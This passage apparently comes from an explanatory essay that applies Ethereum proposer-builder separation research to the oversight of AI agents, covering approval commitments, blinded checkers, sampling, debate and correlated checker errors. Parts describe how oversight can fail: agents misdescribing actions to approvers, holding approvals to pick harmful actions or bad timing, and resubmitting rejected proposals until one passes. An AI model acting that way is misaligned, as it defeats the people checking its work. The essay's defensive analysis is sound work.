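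Randomness is more useful for deciding what to check. In VeriLLM, each computer commits to its whole calculation. After all the commitments are public, a hash of them determines which positions to inspect, so no operator can tell in advance which ones will be checked. If an operator falsified a tenth of the positions and inspectors checked 50 at random, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

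Checking a random sample of an AI agent's actions suits frequent, minor errors better than rare, serious ones. A company could have an agent commit to a batch of 1,000 actions and then randomly choose 50 for a person to read. This would give a fair idea of how often the agent goes wrong, but if only one action were disastrous, the reviewer would have a 95% chance of missing it.

### Competition and doing nothing

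Buterin's plan for PBS depends on several builders competing for each slot, whereas an AI agent usually presents a single action. A company can easily ask several models for proposals, and Drexler's scheme discards most of them. But competition rewards whatever the chooser can see. On Ethereum that is the bid, so a builder can win by using the profits from sandwich attacks to bid more. If a company picks the proposal with the best explanation, competition will improve the explanations but not necessarily the actions.

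*PROVISO* (2026) describes a way to choose between actions that doesn't depend on how they are presented. A separate controller estimates the value of a proposed action and of an alternative at the "commitment point", after an agent has proposed the action but before anything runs. In some cases, the controller can first try both in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. The generators then compete on predicted results, and the choice depends on how well the controller predicts them.

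The last assumption is that an empty slot does little harm, since users' transactions only have to wait. A company using AI can often wait just as safely, for example by leaving old records in a database for another day. But waiting can be harmful when an agent is stopping a break-in on a computer network or has moved only half the data from an old system to a new one.

In *PROVISO*, the proposed action goes ahead unless the controller chooses the alternative, which is the opposite of Ethereum's default. Neither default is right for every action, so a company that copies Ethereum here would need to decide in advance which actions should wait for approval and which are more dangerous to delay.

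### Four kinds of blinding

People use the word "blind" for several arrangements that prevent different things.

| Who is blind | What they can't see | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Authoriser | The content of the proposal | The authoriser copying or altering it for its own benefit |
| Checker | The generator's arguments or identity | The generator talking the checker round, or benefiting from its reputation |
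| Planner, the part of an agent that decides what to do | Text from untrusted sources | Outsiders steering the agent through what it reads |
| Each checker | The other checkers' verdicts | Checkers copying one another |

In Ethereum, the proposer authorises a block without seeing its contents, which is possible because the proposer has almost nothing to judge. In *Proposer/block builder separation-friendly fee market designs*, Buterin wrote that picking the highest fee is so simple that the members of a staking pool could do it in a joint computation that prevents any of them from cheating.

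Copying this literally would be a mistake, because the engineer would sign a hash before learning whether it stood for deleting a test file or the company's customer records. Software developers normally treat that as a defect. TYPO3's *ADR-132*, a design record for a website management system, describes a screen for trying out AI tools where an approval could cover a step the screen had never displayed. The developers fixed this by using one shared hash of the pending actions both when displaying them and when verifying the approval.

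Payment law takes a similar approach. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of the European Union's payment rules, requires banks to make the payer aware of the amount and the recipient. The payer's authentication code works only for that payment and becomes invalid if either detail changes. The payer gets the benefit of a commitment without approving details they haven't seen.

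Approving an action without seeing it can be reasonable if somebody checks the action after it is revealed and before it takes effect. For example, a manager might give an agent two hours of maintenance time on Sunday night, knowing only the cost and the hash of the script. The script is then revealed, and a checker tries it on a copy of the system. The checker needs to see the whole script, have time to finish the check, and be able to stop the script from running on the real system. Nothing irreversible should happen before the check is finished, so any emails would have to wait in an outbox.

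In this arrangement the checker decides what is safe, and the manager only allocates time and money. It might suit a company that buys work from rival suppliers who fear that the company will copy their code without paying. When the work is done inside a single company, there is rarely a reason to hide it from the authoriser.

Blinding the checker addresses the generator's influence more directly. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates a setup in which one AI agent writes a program and another tests it. Both agents receive the task description but keep separate conversation histories. The tester can run a compiled version of the program but can't see the source code, so it can't read the coder's comments. The tester also decides when to submit the program, which gives it an authoriser's power.

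This kind of blinding can be temporary. *Who Verifies the Builder?* recommends designing tests from the specification alone, then reading the code to find what those tests missed. In its experiment, a verifier that started with a fresh context found more of 46 planted faults than the coding agent's own tests did, but it occasionally wrote a test that rejected correct behaviour. A checker that never reads the generator's reasons will sometimes object to a choice that had a good reason.

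Kodathala and colleagues measured a related effect using 15 language models as approvers. The approvers saw either the agent's description of its action or a card that trusted software had written from the action itself. The card raised the share of harmful requests they caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. This shows a large benefit from having trusted software, rather than the generator, describe the action, at least when the generator's description is false.

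Knowing who wrote an answer can also sway a judge. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes that AI judges publish a hash of their score before they learn which model wrote the answer, so that they can't adjust the score afterwards. This doesn't help if the judge recognises the model from its style.

Blinding the planner limits the influence of text written by strangers. *PROVISO* explains that an agent's model bases its next action on everything it has read, whatever the source, so a sentence on a web page can lead it away from what the user wants. One response is CaMeL, which separates planning from execution, according to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026). This protects the generator from strangers but doesn't stop the generator from influencing the checker. Ethereum has no equivalent, since a builder has to read strangers' transactions to do its job.

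Ethereum's attesters can see one another's votes as they arrive. In an AI system, commit-and-reveal would work well for hiding checkers' verdicts from one another. Each checker would publish a hash of its verdict with random padding, and they would all reveal their verdicts together. Within one company, software could instead hold back every verdict until the last one is in, which needs no hash but requires people to trust whoever runs it. Checkers can still make correlated errors under either method.

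### An AI agent proposes a database deletion

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's customer database. Company policy is to delete accounts that closed more than seven years ago, and the agent proposes a command that would delete 1,200 records. A system that borrows Ethereum's commitment but lets everyone see the action could work like this:

1. Software that the agent can't alter writes the action in a standard form, including the database, the command and an expiry time. It stores the action and hashes it.
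2. A checker runs the command on a copy of the database and looks at which records disappear.
3. An engineer sees the action and the checker's verdict, and signs the hash.
4. Just before running the stored action, the software hashes it again. It goes ahead only if the result matches the hash that the engineer signed.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, sets out detailed rules for the approval part of such a system. It requires the approver's screen to show the action itself rather than a separate description, and it forbids the party that proposes an action from approving it. Each approval also contains a unique number and an expiry time (15 minutes in one example) so that nobody can reuse it later.

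If a software fault or the agent itself replaces the command with one that deletes every account, the hashes no longer match and nothing runs.

Suppose the agent's command mistakenly selects accounts by their last login instead of their closing date, as the policy requires. Of the 1,200 accounts selected, 300 belong to customers who still pay every month but never log in. The checker approves the command after it deletes 1,200 old-looking records from the copy. The engineer signs, the hashes match, and the company loses the records of those 300 customers.

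The commitment worked but made no difference, because it only ensured that the company ran the action it had approved. Schrock acknowledges that a valid receipt doesn't show that the approver understood the action or that it was safe.

The data could also change after the approval. If another team imports old accounts, the same command might delete 5,000 records. A lecture from UT Austin recommends that an approval cover the conditions under which it was given and lapse if they change, with a check at the last moment. Here, the engineer could sign a hash of the command together with the list of 1,200 account numbers. The software would lock those records, compare the list and delete them in one step, so that nothing could change in between.

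Even then, the command may do more than its text suggests. Many databases automatically delete linked records, so removing a customer could also remove that customer's invoices. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, found a similar problem with a coding agent. In an environment set up to make this possible, a command that matched its approval exactly had wider effects than the approval covered in 9 of 20 runs. The trial on a copy would reveal the missing invoices only if the checker looked beyond the customer table.

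The checker could catch the login mistake by working out from the policy alone which accounts should be removed, before it sees the agent's command. It would then find 300 accounts on the agent's list that weren't on its own. But if the policy said "inactive accounts" instead of "closed accounts", the checker might also choose accounts by last login, and the two lists would match.

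## What theory says about withholding, concentration and checking

In the database example, software ran the stored command as soon as the engineer signed, so the AI agent couldn't withdraw it. A builder under EIP-7732 keeps the payload until after the proposer has committed, so the builder can still withhold it.

### Fair exchange

*Fair Exchange in Proposer-Builder Separation*, a design note for a blockchain protocol called HotShot, treats the deal between builder and proposer as an instance of fair exchange, an old problem in cryptography. Each has something the other wants, but neither wants to hand it over first, because the builder fears theft and the proposer fears that the block will never appear.

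The note cites a 1980 result that no deterministic procedure can guarantee a fair exchange between two parties who distrust each other. Intuitively, messages arrive in some order, so one side gets everything it wanted before the other does and can then stop.

Simple commit-and-reveal gives this advantage to the builder, because the builder reveals last. Even a builder that isn't malicious could use it, for example if someone whose trade has gone bad bribes it to keep the block hidden. Whoever builds the next block also has to start without knowing what is in this one.

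A third party solves the problem if it is trustworthy. In MEV-Boost, the relay already has the payload when the proposer signs, so the builder can't withhold it unless the relay helps.

A committee can replace the relay. The builder splits its block into pieces, one for each member, so that a majority can reassemble the block but a minority learns nothing. Once the network has settled on the commitment, the majority reveals the block whether or not the builder still wants this. But a majority could also reassemble the block early and copy the trades without leaving a trace.

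EIP-7732's timeliness committee never holds the payload in advance, so it can't force the builder to reveal it. D'Amato and colleagues call their design a "trust-free fair exchange". That description is roughly right for the builder and the proposer, but it leaves out the users whose transactions are in the payload.

A builder's incentive to withhold depends on whether it still owes its bid if it does so. Take the builder from the earlier example, which bid 0.40 ETH for a payload it expected to be worth 0.50. Suppose prices move after the proposer commits, and the payload is now worth 0.20. Under EIP-7732, the builder owes 0.40 whether or not it reveals the payload, so it reveals it and recovers 0.20. The HotShot note suggests that the builder pay its bid only if the block goes through, and otherwise lose a small deposit. With a deposit of 0.10 ETH, revealing would cost the builder 0.20 and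 withholding only 0.10, so it would withhold.

Under EIP-7732, builders gain from withholding a payload only when its value has fallen below zero. EIP-7732 is therefore the stricter of the two unless the deposit is at least as large as the bid.

### The free option

*Free option problem*, a 2024 note by Ethereum researchers, points out that a builder's bid may be far smaller than the loss the builder avoids by cancelling a bad trade. *The Free Option Problem in ePBS*, a post on Flashbots' forum, compares this to a casino that lets you cancel any roulette spin after seeing where the ball lands. You would bet as much as the casino allowed and cancel a bit more than half the time.

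Mazorra, Öz and colleagues (2025), in *The Free Option Problem of ePBS*, worked out how much a builder would bet. In their model, the builder uses its own payload to buy a token from a trading pool, and watches the token's price on an outside exchange before deciding whether to reveal. If the pool and the exchange start at the same price, the builder's profit is approximately

Π(y) = μ + r·y − y²/L,

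where y is the amount it spends at the starting price, r is the change in the outside price since the commitment, L is the value of the pool's holdings of the token, and μ is everything else the builder earns from the block. The term y²/L is the extra cost of a large purchase, which pushes up the pool's price.

A builder that had to reveal would choose its purchase y to maximise its average profit, the average of Π(y). If the price is as likely to fall as to rise, it would buy nothing. A builder that can withhold never has to accept a loss, so it maximises the average of max(0, Π(y)). When μ is zero and price changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its best purchase is about 0.61 × σ × L.

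The pool in the earlier sandwich example held ETH worth about $118 million. If the price typically moved by 0.1% during the window, the builder would buy about $72,000 of ETH. It would reveal the block only if the price rose by more than 0.061%, which happens 27% of the time, and leave the slot empty the other 73%. Its average gain would be about $12 before trading fees. This gain grows with the square of volatility, so at 0.5% the builder would buy $360,000 of ETH and make about $300 on average.

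Real blocks also contain fees and other profits, which the builder gives up by withholding, so it withholds only when its trade has lost more than the rest of the block is worth. Mazorra and colleagues conclude that protecting users from other kinds of MEV makes withholding more likely, because it makes blocks less valuable. The people who supply the pool's funds lose most, because the builder cancels the trades on which they would have gained.

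To estimate how often this would happen, the study examined 1,877,729 blocks from January 2024 to early March 2025, each containing a trade by one of 23 large firms that exploit price differences between pools and exchanges. It treated the firm and the builder as one business, valued the trades at prices on the Binance exchange over the next 8 seconds, and counted the blocks that would have ended up losing money. One block by a builder called Titan was worth 0.058 ETH at the start of its slot. After about 3.5 seconds, a fall in the price of ETH had wiped out the profit, and by the end of the 8 seconds the block would have lost 0.064 ETH.

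Withholding would have been profitable in 0.82% of blocks. If that rate held for every slot, withholding would leave about 59 of a day's 7,200 slots empty. On 4 March 2025, a volatile day, the rate was 6.1%. The rate also varied by builder, from 0.66% for Titan to 23% for a tiny builder that relied almost entirely on this kind of trading.

These blocks are from a time when builders had no such option. With it, they would probably have made larger trades, so the true rate could be higher. But some of the price movements may have come from the firms' own trades on Binance, which would make the estimate too high.

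### Two remedies and the current deadlines

Ethereum could give builders less time or charge them for withholding. Mazorra and colleagues tested both on the same blocks, and the table compares the average with 5 August 2024, another volatile day. The last column is the total loss that builders would have avoided that day by withholding.

| Remedy | Average rate of withholding | Rate on 5 August 2024 | Losses avoided that day |
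|---|---|---|---|
| None (8 seconds) | 0.82% | 3.8% | 48.2 ETH |
| 4-second window | Under 0.41% | 2.1% | 11.6 ETH |
| 2-second window | Under 0.19% | 0.8% | 2.8 ETH |
| Penalty of 0.075 ETH | About 0.2% | 1.6% | 38.1 ETH |
| Penalty of 0.5 ETH | 0.11% | 0.3% | 22.3 ETH |

Penalties stop most withholding but not the most profitable cases. On that August day, seven blocks accounted for more than half of the total, and a builder facing a loss of several ETH will pay a 0.5 ETH penalty to avoid it. A shorter window works better against these cases because prices have less time to move.

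Each remedy has a drawback. Penalties require builders to have more capital, which makes it harder for new ones to enter. A shorter window removes some of the extra time that was the main reason for the upgrade. A reply in *The Free Option Problem in ePBS* explains that the beacon block, the payload and the blobs each need a different deadline for Ethereum to make full use of the slot.

Mazorra and colleagues also tried a penalty that rises each time a builder withholds a block and falls slightly each time one delivers. With a target of one withheld block in 1,000, each withheld block would add about 0.012 ETH to the penalty, and it would take 999 delivered blocks to cancel that increase. This reduced the average withholding rate to 0.096% with an average penalty of 0.104 ETH, about a fifth of the fixed penalty that achieved a similar result. *Dynamic Penalties for ePBS* turns the idea into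 a detailed proposal and suggests combining it with fixed rewards for delivery.

The 8-second window comes from an earlier set of deadlines, under which payloads were due after 4 seconds and blobs after 10. A builder could reveal its payload on time and still make the slot empty by withholding the blobs. Blobs took about 2 seconds to spread through the network, so the builder could wait until 8 seconds to decide whether to release them.

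In the current text of EIP-7732, the payload is due after 6 seconds and the committee votes on the blobs by the 9-second mark. With the same 2-second allowance, the builder has about 7 seconds to decide. The study found that a 6-second window would cut withholding by a little over a third, so a 7-second window should give an average withholding rate between 0.5% and 0.8%.

The window could be longer, though. Ethereum now spreads blob data in pieces, and a builder could send almost enough pieces for others to reconstruct the data, then hold back the rest. The missing pieces might take only 0.4 seconds to spread, plus some time for reconstruction. The builder could then wait more than 8 seconds, so the study's main figure is still a reasonable guide.

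In *Soliciting stakeholder feedback on Glamsterdam headliners*, Flashbots supported the upgrade, assuming developers could sufficiently mitigate this problem, but the current text still has no penalty for withholding.

### Approvals an AI agent can hold

An AI agent has a similar option if it can get an action approved and then decide whether and when to carry it out. Suppose an agent gets 20 actions approved in the morning, each valid all day, and carries out five. The reviewer approved one harmful action by mistake, so 5% of the approved actions are harmful. If the agent includes that action in its five, perhaps because it scores well on whatever the agent was trained to achieve, 20% of the actions it carries out are harmful. The agent could also choose a bad moment, for example by waiting to restart a server until the backup server is down.

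A short expiry time corresponds to a shorter window. A penalty for unused approvals would be a mistake, because an agent that learns an approved action has become dangerous should drop it, whereas on Ethereum dropping the payload is the harm. It makes more sense to let an AI agent cancel an approval at any time but not save it for later. The approval software would run the action immediately or at a time the approver had chosen, and a cancelled action would need a new approval.

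### Why separation helps proposers more than builders

PBS was meant to stop large staking pools from growing at the expense of small validators. In *Centralization in Block Building and Proposer-Builder Separation*, Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2024) used mathematical models to test whether it would.

They began without separation. Some validators can extract more from a block than others, and each decides how much to stake, given that staking costs money. If the best validator has at least k rivals who can extract at least a fraction γ of what it can, its share of all stake is at most

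1 − γk/(k + γ).

The best validator could hold 67% of the stake if it had one rival half as good, but at most about 17.5% if it had ten rivals 90% as good. So, at least in this model, differences in skill produce a few large validators rather than a single winner.

In a second model, validators restake everything they earn. The best one then ends up with nearly all the stake, but how fast depends on its lead. Suppose it starts with 10% and the next best earns r per block. Cutting its advantage from 0.5r to 0.1r can mean that it needs roughly 100,000 times as many blocks to reach 33%. (In the paper's units, r is the reward of the least skilled validator.)

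Separation is supposed to remove that lead. In the ideal version, every proposer takes the highest bid, so they all earn the same from a given block. Bahrani and colleagues also consider proposers who build their own blocks whenever they can beat the best bid. With k equally skilled builders competing, one proposer's expected income is at most 1 + O(1/log k) times another's, a bound that approaches 1 as k grows.

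That notation omits the actual numbers, which matter because Ethereum has few serious builders. If block values follow an exponential distribution, the proof implies that a skilled proposer could earn up to 1.9 times as much as a hobbyist when there are five builders, and up to 1.3 times as much when there are fifty. Without builders, the hobbyist would extract nothing.

The result also assumes that proposers earn nothing from a builder's block beyond the bid, that no proposer is better at building than the builders, and that extremely valuable blocks are not too common. If a few blocks are worth vastly more than the rest, a proposer who rarely beats the builders could still earn far more than one who never tries.

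Bahrani and colleagues deliberately left out concentration among builders. Wang and colleagues included it in their 2026 model of ePBS. In a simulation with 50 builders and 50 proposers, the builder with the most valuable block won 97% of the auctions, and proposers received 95.4% of the blocks' value.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone earns the same to close to 1 when one party earns nearly everything. It was 0.84 for builders' profits under ePBS, compared with 0.17 when randomly chosen validators made their own blocks. This comparison makes ePBS look worse than it is, because the builders were dividing less than 5% of the value. The baseline also leaves out large pools' advantage in skill, which is the problem PBS was designed to solve. The result is more worrying as a measure of who decides what goes into blocks.

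Their model includes a formula for how an auction favours attacks. If a fraction θ of candidate blocks contain an attack, and those blocks are ω times as likely to win as the others, the fraction of winning blocks with an attack is

ωθ / (1 + θ(ω − 1)).

Half the winning blocks contain an attack when θ is 20% and ω is 4. The same calculation applies to a company that chooses among AI proposals by score. If a fifth of the proposals have a fault that raises their score, and this makes them four times as likely to be chosen as sound ones, half of the chosen proposals will be faulty.

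One proposed change to the auction, selling the right to propose a block well before its slot, could concentrate power further. *Centralization in Attester-Proposer Separation* (2024) argues that the builder who expects to do best on average would then win every auction. When builders bid at the last moment, other builders can still win the blocks for which they have better trades.

*From PBS to ePBS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies how concentration could return among proposers. Under ePBS, a proposer can look at the early bids, show them to other builders and wait for better offers. Builders who expect this may bid nothing at first to hide what their blocks are worth, or overpay to end the auction immediately. Waiting also makes the network more likely to reject the block, so the proposer can end up with less than if it had been unable to wait.

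A proposer would do better if it could promise not to use early bids this way. Large staking companies can make this promise more credibly because they have reputations to protect. Liu and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could enforce the promise for any proposer, and in their calculations this raised proposers' revenue by about 25% to 27%.

### When checking is easier than producing

Someone has to check a block's contents no matter how the proposer chooses the block. A weak checker can do this only if checking a block takes much less work than producing one.

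On Ethereum, checking a block takes less computation than building a profitable one. Ten transactions can go in about 3.6 million different orders, and a builder has to search among them for a profitable one, while an attester runs only the order the builder chose.

Sometimes you can check an answer without repeating the work. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To test somebody else's answer with Freivalds' check, you multiply the answer by a random list of zeros and ones, multiply the second table by the same list and the first table by the result, and see whether the two final lists agree. This takes about 3 million multiplications, and a wrong answer passes at most half the time. The chance that it passes 20 rounds with fresh random lists is less than one in a million.

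Much of what people want to know about an AI system's work cannot be checked with such a shortcut. One example can prove that a program has a security hole, but proving that it has none can mean considering every way of running it, which may take longer than writing the program did.

Computer scientists study this gap through interactive proofs, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in the 1980s. A weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust, choosing its questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them. A good procedure is complete, meaning an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim. It is also sound, meaning no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

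Soundness would be very useful against a persuasive generator, but it holds only if the claim is definitely true or false, a false claim has a known chance of failing each check, and the verifier carries out every check correctly.

### A human verifier who makes mistakes

People don't carry out every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the theory to a person reviewing a claim by a large language model (LLM). The reviewer asks for details, checks them, and rejects the claim if any check fails. Each passed check adds to a running score, and the reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches a threshold. Asking only for an explanation doesn't count, so a model can't get a claim accepted by sounding convincing.

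The score starts at 1. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest chance that the reviewer does the check correctly. Each pass multiplies the score by 1/q̄, where

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

A threshold of 1/δ keeps the chance of accepting a false claim below δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the reviewer has asked.

In one of their examples, the reviewer uses Freivalds' check and can accept at most a 5% chance of approving a wrong answer, so the threshold is 20. With q at one half and c at about 99%, each pass roughly doubles the score. The score reaches 15 after four passes and 31 after five, so the reviewer needs five. Doing the multiplication by hand would be a perfect check in principle, but the example assumes a 6% chance that the reviewer gets it wrong, which is too high.

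More checks also give a correct answer more chances to be rejected, because the model may answer badly or the reviewer may make a mistake. In the example, five checks accept a correct answer at least 91% of the time. The comparison depends on assumed error rates, and the full multiplication is also good enough if its assumed difficulty is halved. No people took part in the study. A second model acted as the reviewer in its simulations, and whether accepted answers were more accurate depended on the task and the models.

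Random checks also work badly when a fault is in only one place. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 200 requirements and fails one. A reviewer who picks a requirement at random each time would need 598 checks to bring the chance of missing the failure below 5%, so checking all 200 would be quicker. Freivalds' check avoids this problem because a single wrong number has a good chance of affecting the result.

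A reviewer can still follow up on anything suspicious, as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random. When the checker is itself a model, the hard part is finding q. The checker's average accuracy on a test isn't enough, because the limit has to hold for any generator.

### Debate between two models

AI debate gives a weak verifier some help by having two models argue for opposing answers, with a person or a weaker model as judge. Suppose the models disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices. Each states a subtotal for both halves. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and they repeat the process with that half. After ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read. The honest model wins, and the judge only has to add pairs of subtotals and check that one invoice.

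Debate between two models works only if the question can be divided into steps and the judge can settle the last one. At least one model must also argue for the truth and be able to find where the other went wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, formal studies of debate have shown that a few human judgements can be enough to catch a false claim, but these studies treat those judgements as correct by definition.

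Debate also depends on the models disagreeing. If both misread the same invoice, they agree on the wrong total and neither points out the error to the judge.

### What correlated errors do to a second check

Suppose an AI generator makes 1,000 proposals and 20 are bad. A checker that misses 10% of bad proposals lets 2 through. But the 10% may have been measured on many kinds of errors, and the checker may do much worse on the kinds this generator makes. If it misses half of the 20, 10 get through.

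Now add a second checker with the same miss rate, and let a proposal go ahead only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a bad proposal is the miss rate squared. If they miss exactly the same proposals, the second checker adds nothing. In between, for a miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their misses, the chance that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

| Miss rate of each checker | One checker | Two, independent | Two, correlation of 0.3 | Two, same misses |
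|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 6.5 | 10 |

Each number is the average count of bad proposals, out of 20, that get through. Even a modest correlation matters a lot when the checkers are good. At a 10% miss rate, a correlation of 0.3 lets through almost four times as many bad proposals as independent errors would. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real models' errors are correlated.

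Suppose 10 of the 20 bad proposals have a fault that no model of a certain kind can detect, and each checker of that kind independently misses 10% of the other 10. On average, one checker lets through 11 bad proposals, two let through 10.1, and a hundred still let through 10.

A weaker checker can therefore be more useful than a second copy of a strong one. If the strong checker lets 10 bad proposals through, an identical copy will miss the same 10, while a weaker checker that misses 30% of bad proposals, independently of the first, will let about 3 of them through.

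Checkers with independent errors together block more good proposals than a single checker does. If each wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 good proposals, one checker blocks 49 and two block about 96. Somebody then has to review the blocked proposals again or do without them.

The generator may also be able to resubmit a bad proposal in a new form after each rejection. If every version has an independent 10% chance of getting past the checker, about 27% of bad proposals get through within three attempts and 41% within five. Out of 20 bad proposals, that is about 5 or 8, compared with 2 if each gets only one attempt. A limit on attempts, like the lockout after three refusals in the gateway by Kodathala and colleagues, keeps this number down even if the checker doesn't improve.

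## What has happened on Ethereum since 2022

In Bahrani and colleagues' model, buying blocks evens out proposers' incomes as long as several skilled builders compete to sell them. Validators have been able to buy blocks through MEV-Boost since Ethereum switched to proof-of-stake (the Merge) on 15 September 2022. Every block is public and relays publish what they deliver, so researchers have four years of records to compare with the model.

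### Most proposers buy their blocks

Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation*, examined all 1.4 million blocks from the Merge to 31 March 2023. They counted a block as bought if any of the eleven relays then known reported delivering it, or if it contained the usual payment from builder to proposer. The share of bought blocks rose from about 20% on the first day to over 85% on 3 November 2022, then stayed between 85% and 94% on every day but one.

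Flashbots, which wrote MEV-Boost, reported in its 2023 review, *Merge Anniversary*, that half of all validators ran the software within a month and 90% within two. Use has stayed high since. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts MEV-Boost's share of blocks at over 92.5% in December 2025.

### A few builders make nearly all of them

Heimbach and colleagues found 133 builders in those first six and a half months, but from November 2022 three of them made more than half of all blocks. Mancino and Sevim cite a later measurement in which three builders made about 80%. The newest figures come from Rated's *PBS Landscape*, a dashboard that covered about 7,000 blocks, or roughly one day, in June 2026.

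| Period | Largest builders | Combined share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to March 2023 | Flashbots, builder0x69, Beaverbuild | Over 50% | Heimbach and colleagues |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | Three builders | About 80% | Mancino and Sevim |
| September 2024 | Titan, Beaverbuild | 87.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Titan (50.6%), BuilderNet (29.9%), Quasar (15.5%) | 96.0% | Rated |

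Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of firms' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly. Heimbach and colleagues calculated about 0.17 for builders from November 2022 onwards, which is what six equal firms would produce. The June 2026 shares give 0.37, equivalent to fewer than three equal firms.

That calculation treats BuilderNet as one builder, although several operators run it. Flashbots, Beaverbuild and the software company Nethermind set it up to make block building less concentrated. Its operators run builder software inside secure hardware and share the transactions they receive. In 2025, when Beaverbuild and Titan each had about 40% of the market, Beaverbuild gave up its own builder to join BuilderNet.

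Beaverbuild's move to BuilderNet seems to have had the opposite effect. In *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*, Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026) traced payments on the blockchain and found that most of Beaverbuild's big customers didn't follow it. Some went to Titan, and others began sending their trades to every builder. Rosenmayr and Samadi think these customers left because BuilderNet was slower and its operators had to run Flashbots' standard code without improvements of their own. Their employer, Greenfield, has invested in Titan's parent company, so their explanation calls for some caution, though anyone can check the payments.

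They also measured each builder's surplus, which is the ETH it has gained by the end of a block after paying the proposer. Titan makes about half of all blocks but collects 80% to 85% of the total surplus. Builders later refund part of their surplus to the traders who sent them transactions, so not all of it is profit.

### Why private transactions matter

All builders can see the public mempool, so none of them can earn much from it. Suppose the public transactions make a block worth 1 ETH to any builder, and one builder also has a private trade that adds 0.3 ETH. That builder can bid slightly more than 1 ETH, win, and keep nearly 0.3 ETH.

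Builders therefore compete for order flow, the stream of transactions from a particular trader or application. Many traders send their transactions to only one builder, which keeps rivals from copying their strategies. In return, the builder may offer them an exact position in the block or a refund.

To measure how common this is, Zhang and colleagues examined 5.2 million blocks from September 2023 to August 2025. They grouped trades by the program on Ethereum that each one called, which gave 164,249 separate flows. For each week, they compared the builders that a flow paid with the builders' shares of all blocks:

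D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / sᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the flow's payments that went to builder i, and sᵢ is that builder's share of the week's blocks. If the payments match market share, D is zero. If a flow pays only one builder, and that builder makes 40% of blocks, D is about 0.92 with natural logarithms. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each week's D by the square root of the flow's payments, so that tiny flows would count for little, and added up the weekly scores. A flow that paid this builder 100 ETH a week would score about 9.2 each week and pass their threshold of 108 after 12 weeks.

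They classed 75 flows as exclusive, and these supplied 71% of builders' revenue from trading. They chose the threshold that best sorted 175 contracts whose type they already knew, but it also wrongly caught the main entry point to Uniswap, a public exchange, which they removed by hand. The 71% is therefore an estimate, but even a large error would leave exclusive flows as a major source of income.

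Some of the flows belong to firms that trade between Ethereum and outside exchanges. Zhang and colleagues found 322 such flows, which brought in 23% of trading revenue. Nine of them had exclusive ties to large builders and accounted for 71% of that money.

Several of these trading firms have owned builders. SCP owned Beaverbuild, and Wintermute ran rsync-builder until December 2025. Rosenmayr and Samadi looked at the seven addresses that paid the most in priority fees over 30 days in 2026 and judged that five had exclusive arrangements with builders. Four favoured Titan, including Wintermute and the trading bots Maestro and Banana Gun, which run on the messaging app Telegram. The fifth was a sandwich bot that seemed to fund the bids of a builder called bobTheBuilder by passing it all of its profits, possibly because the same people run both.

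A builder's size also attracts order flow. A trader who sends a transaction only to a builder with half the market waits two slots on average. With a builder that has 1% of the market, the average wait is 100 slots, or 20 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PBS inevitably leads to concentration. They found that the market shares of the builders Titan and Beaverbuild rose along with their exclusive income until about October 2024, after which the link weakened. They take this as a sign that size alone now keeps the leaders in place. Rosenmayr and Samadi disagree, pointing out that Wintermute and Maestro both changed builders when it suited them, so Titan has to keep winning its customers.

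"Inevitably" is too strong, because the data are correlations from a single network. Quasar entered the market around 2025 and was building 15.5% of blocks by June 2026, partly by winning blocks that earned it no profit. But a market can be open to newcomers who can afford to forgo profit and still have only two or three large builders at any one time.

### What small proposers earn

Heimbach and colleagues found that proposers who bought blocks earned much more than those who built their own. On most days, the 25th percentile of proposers' earnings from bought blocks was higher than the 75th percentile from self-built blocks.

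An April 2024 copy of Rated's *PBS Landscape* gives averages for about a day. Proposers received 0.1734 ETH in fees and MEV per block for the 6,573 blocks that came from outside builders, compared with 0.0131 ETH for the 569 they built themselves. Both kinds of block also earned them a fixed reward of about 0.04 ETH each.

With 32 million ETH staked, someone running a single 32 ETH validator proposes about 2.6 blocks a year. At those averages, buying blocks would bring in 0.46 ETH a year, a 1.4% return on the stake, while building them would bring in 0.03 ETH, or 0.1%.

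Proposers probably gain less from buying blocks than the difference in average value between bought and self-built blocks suggests. MEV-Boost lets a proposer set a minimum bid and build its own block if no offer reaches it. Some self-built blocks therefore come from times when any block would have been worth little. A few very valuable blocks also raise the average for bought ones.

*Merge Anniversary* reports that all proposers who used MEV-Boost received the same median reward. Flashbots has an interest in that result, but it makes sense, because builders want to win the slot whoever owns it. Big pools are still more likely to get one of the rare blocks worth many ETH. A pool with thousands of validators gets them regularly, while a hobbyist who proposes two or three blocks a year may never get one.

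Proposers' share of the money has fallen as builders have become more concentrated. In the first months, proposers received more than ten times as much as builders kept. According to Rosenmayr and Samadi, proposers received $1.36 billion from the start of 2024 to August 2026, while builders kept $404 million, or 23% of the total. In many recent weeks, builders have kept more than 26%.

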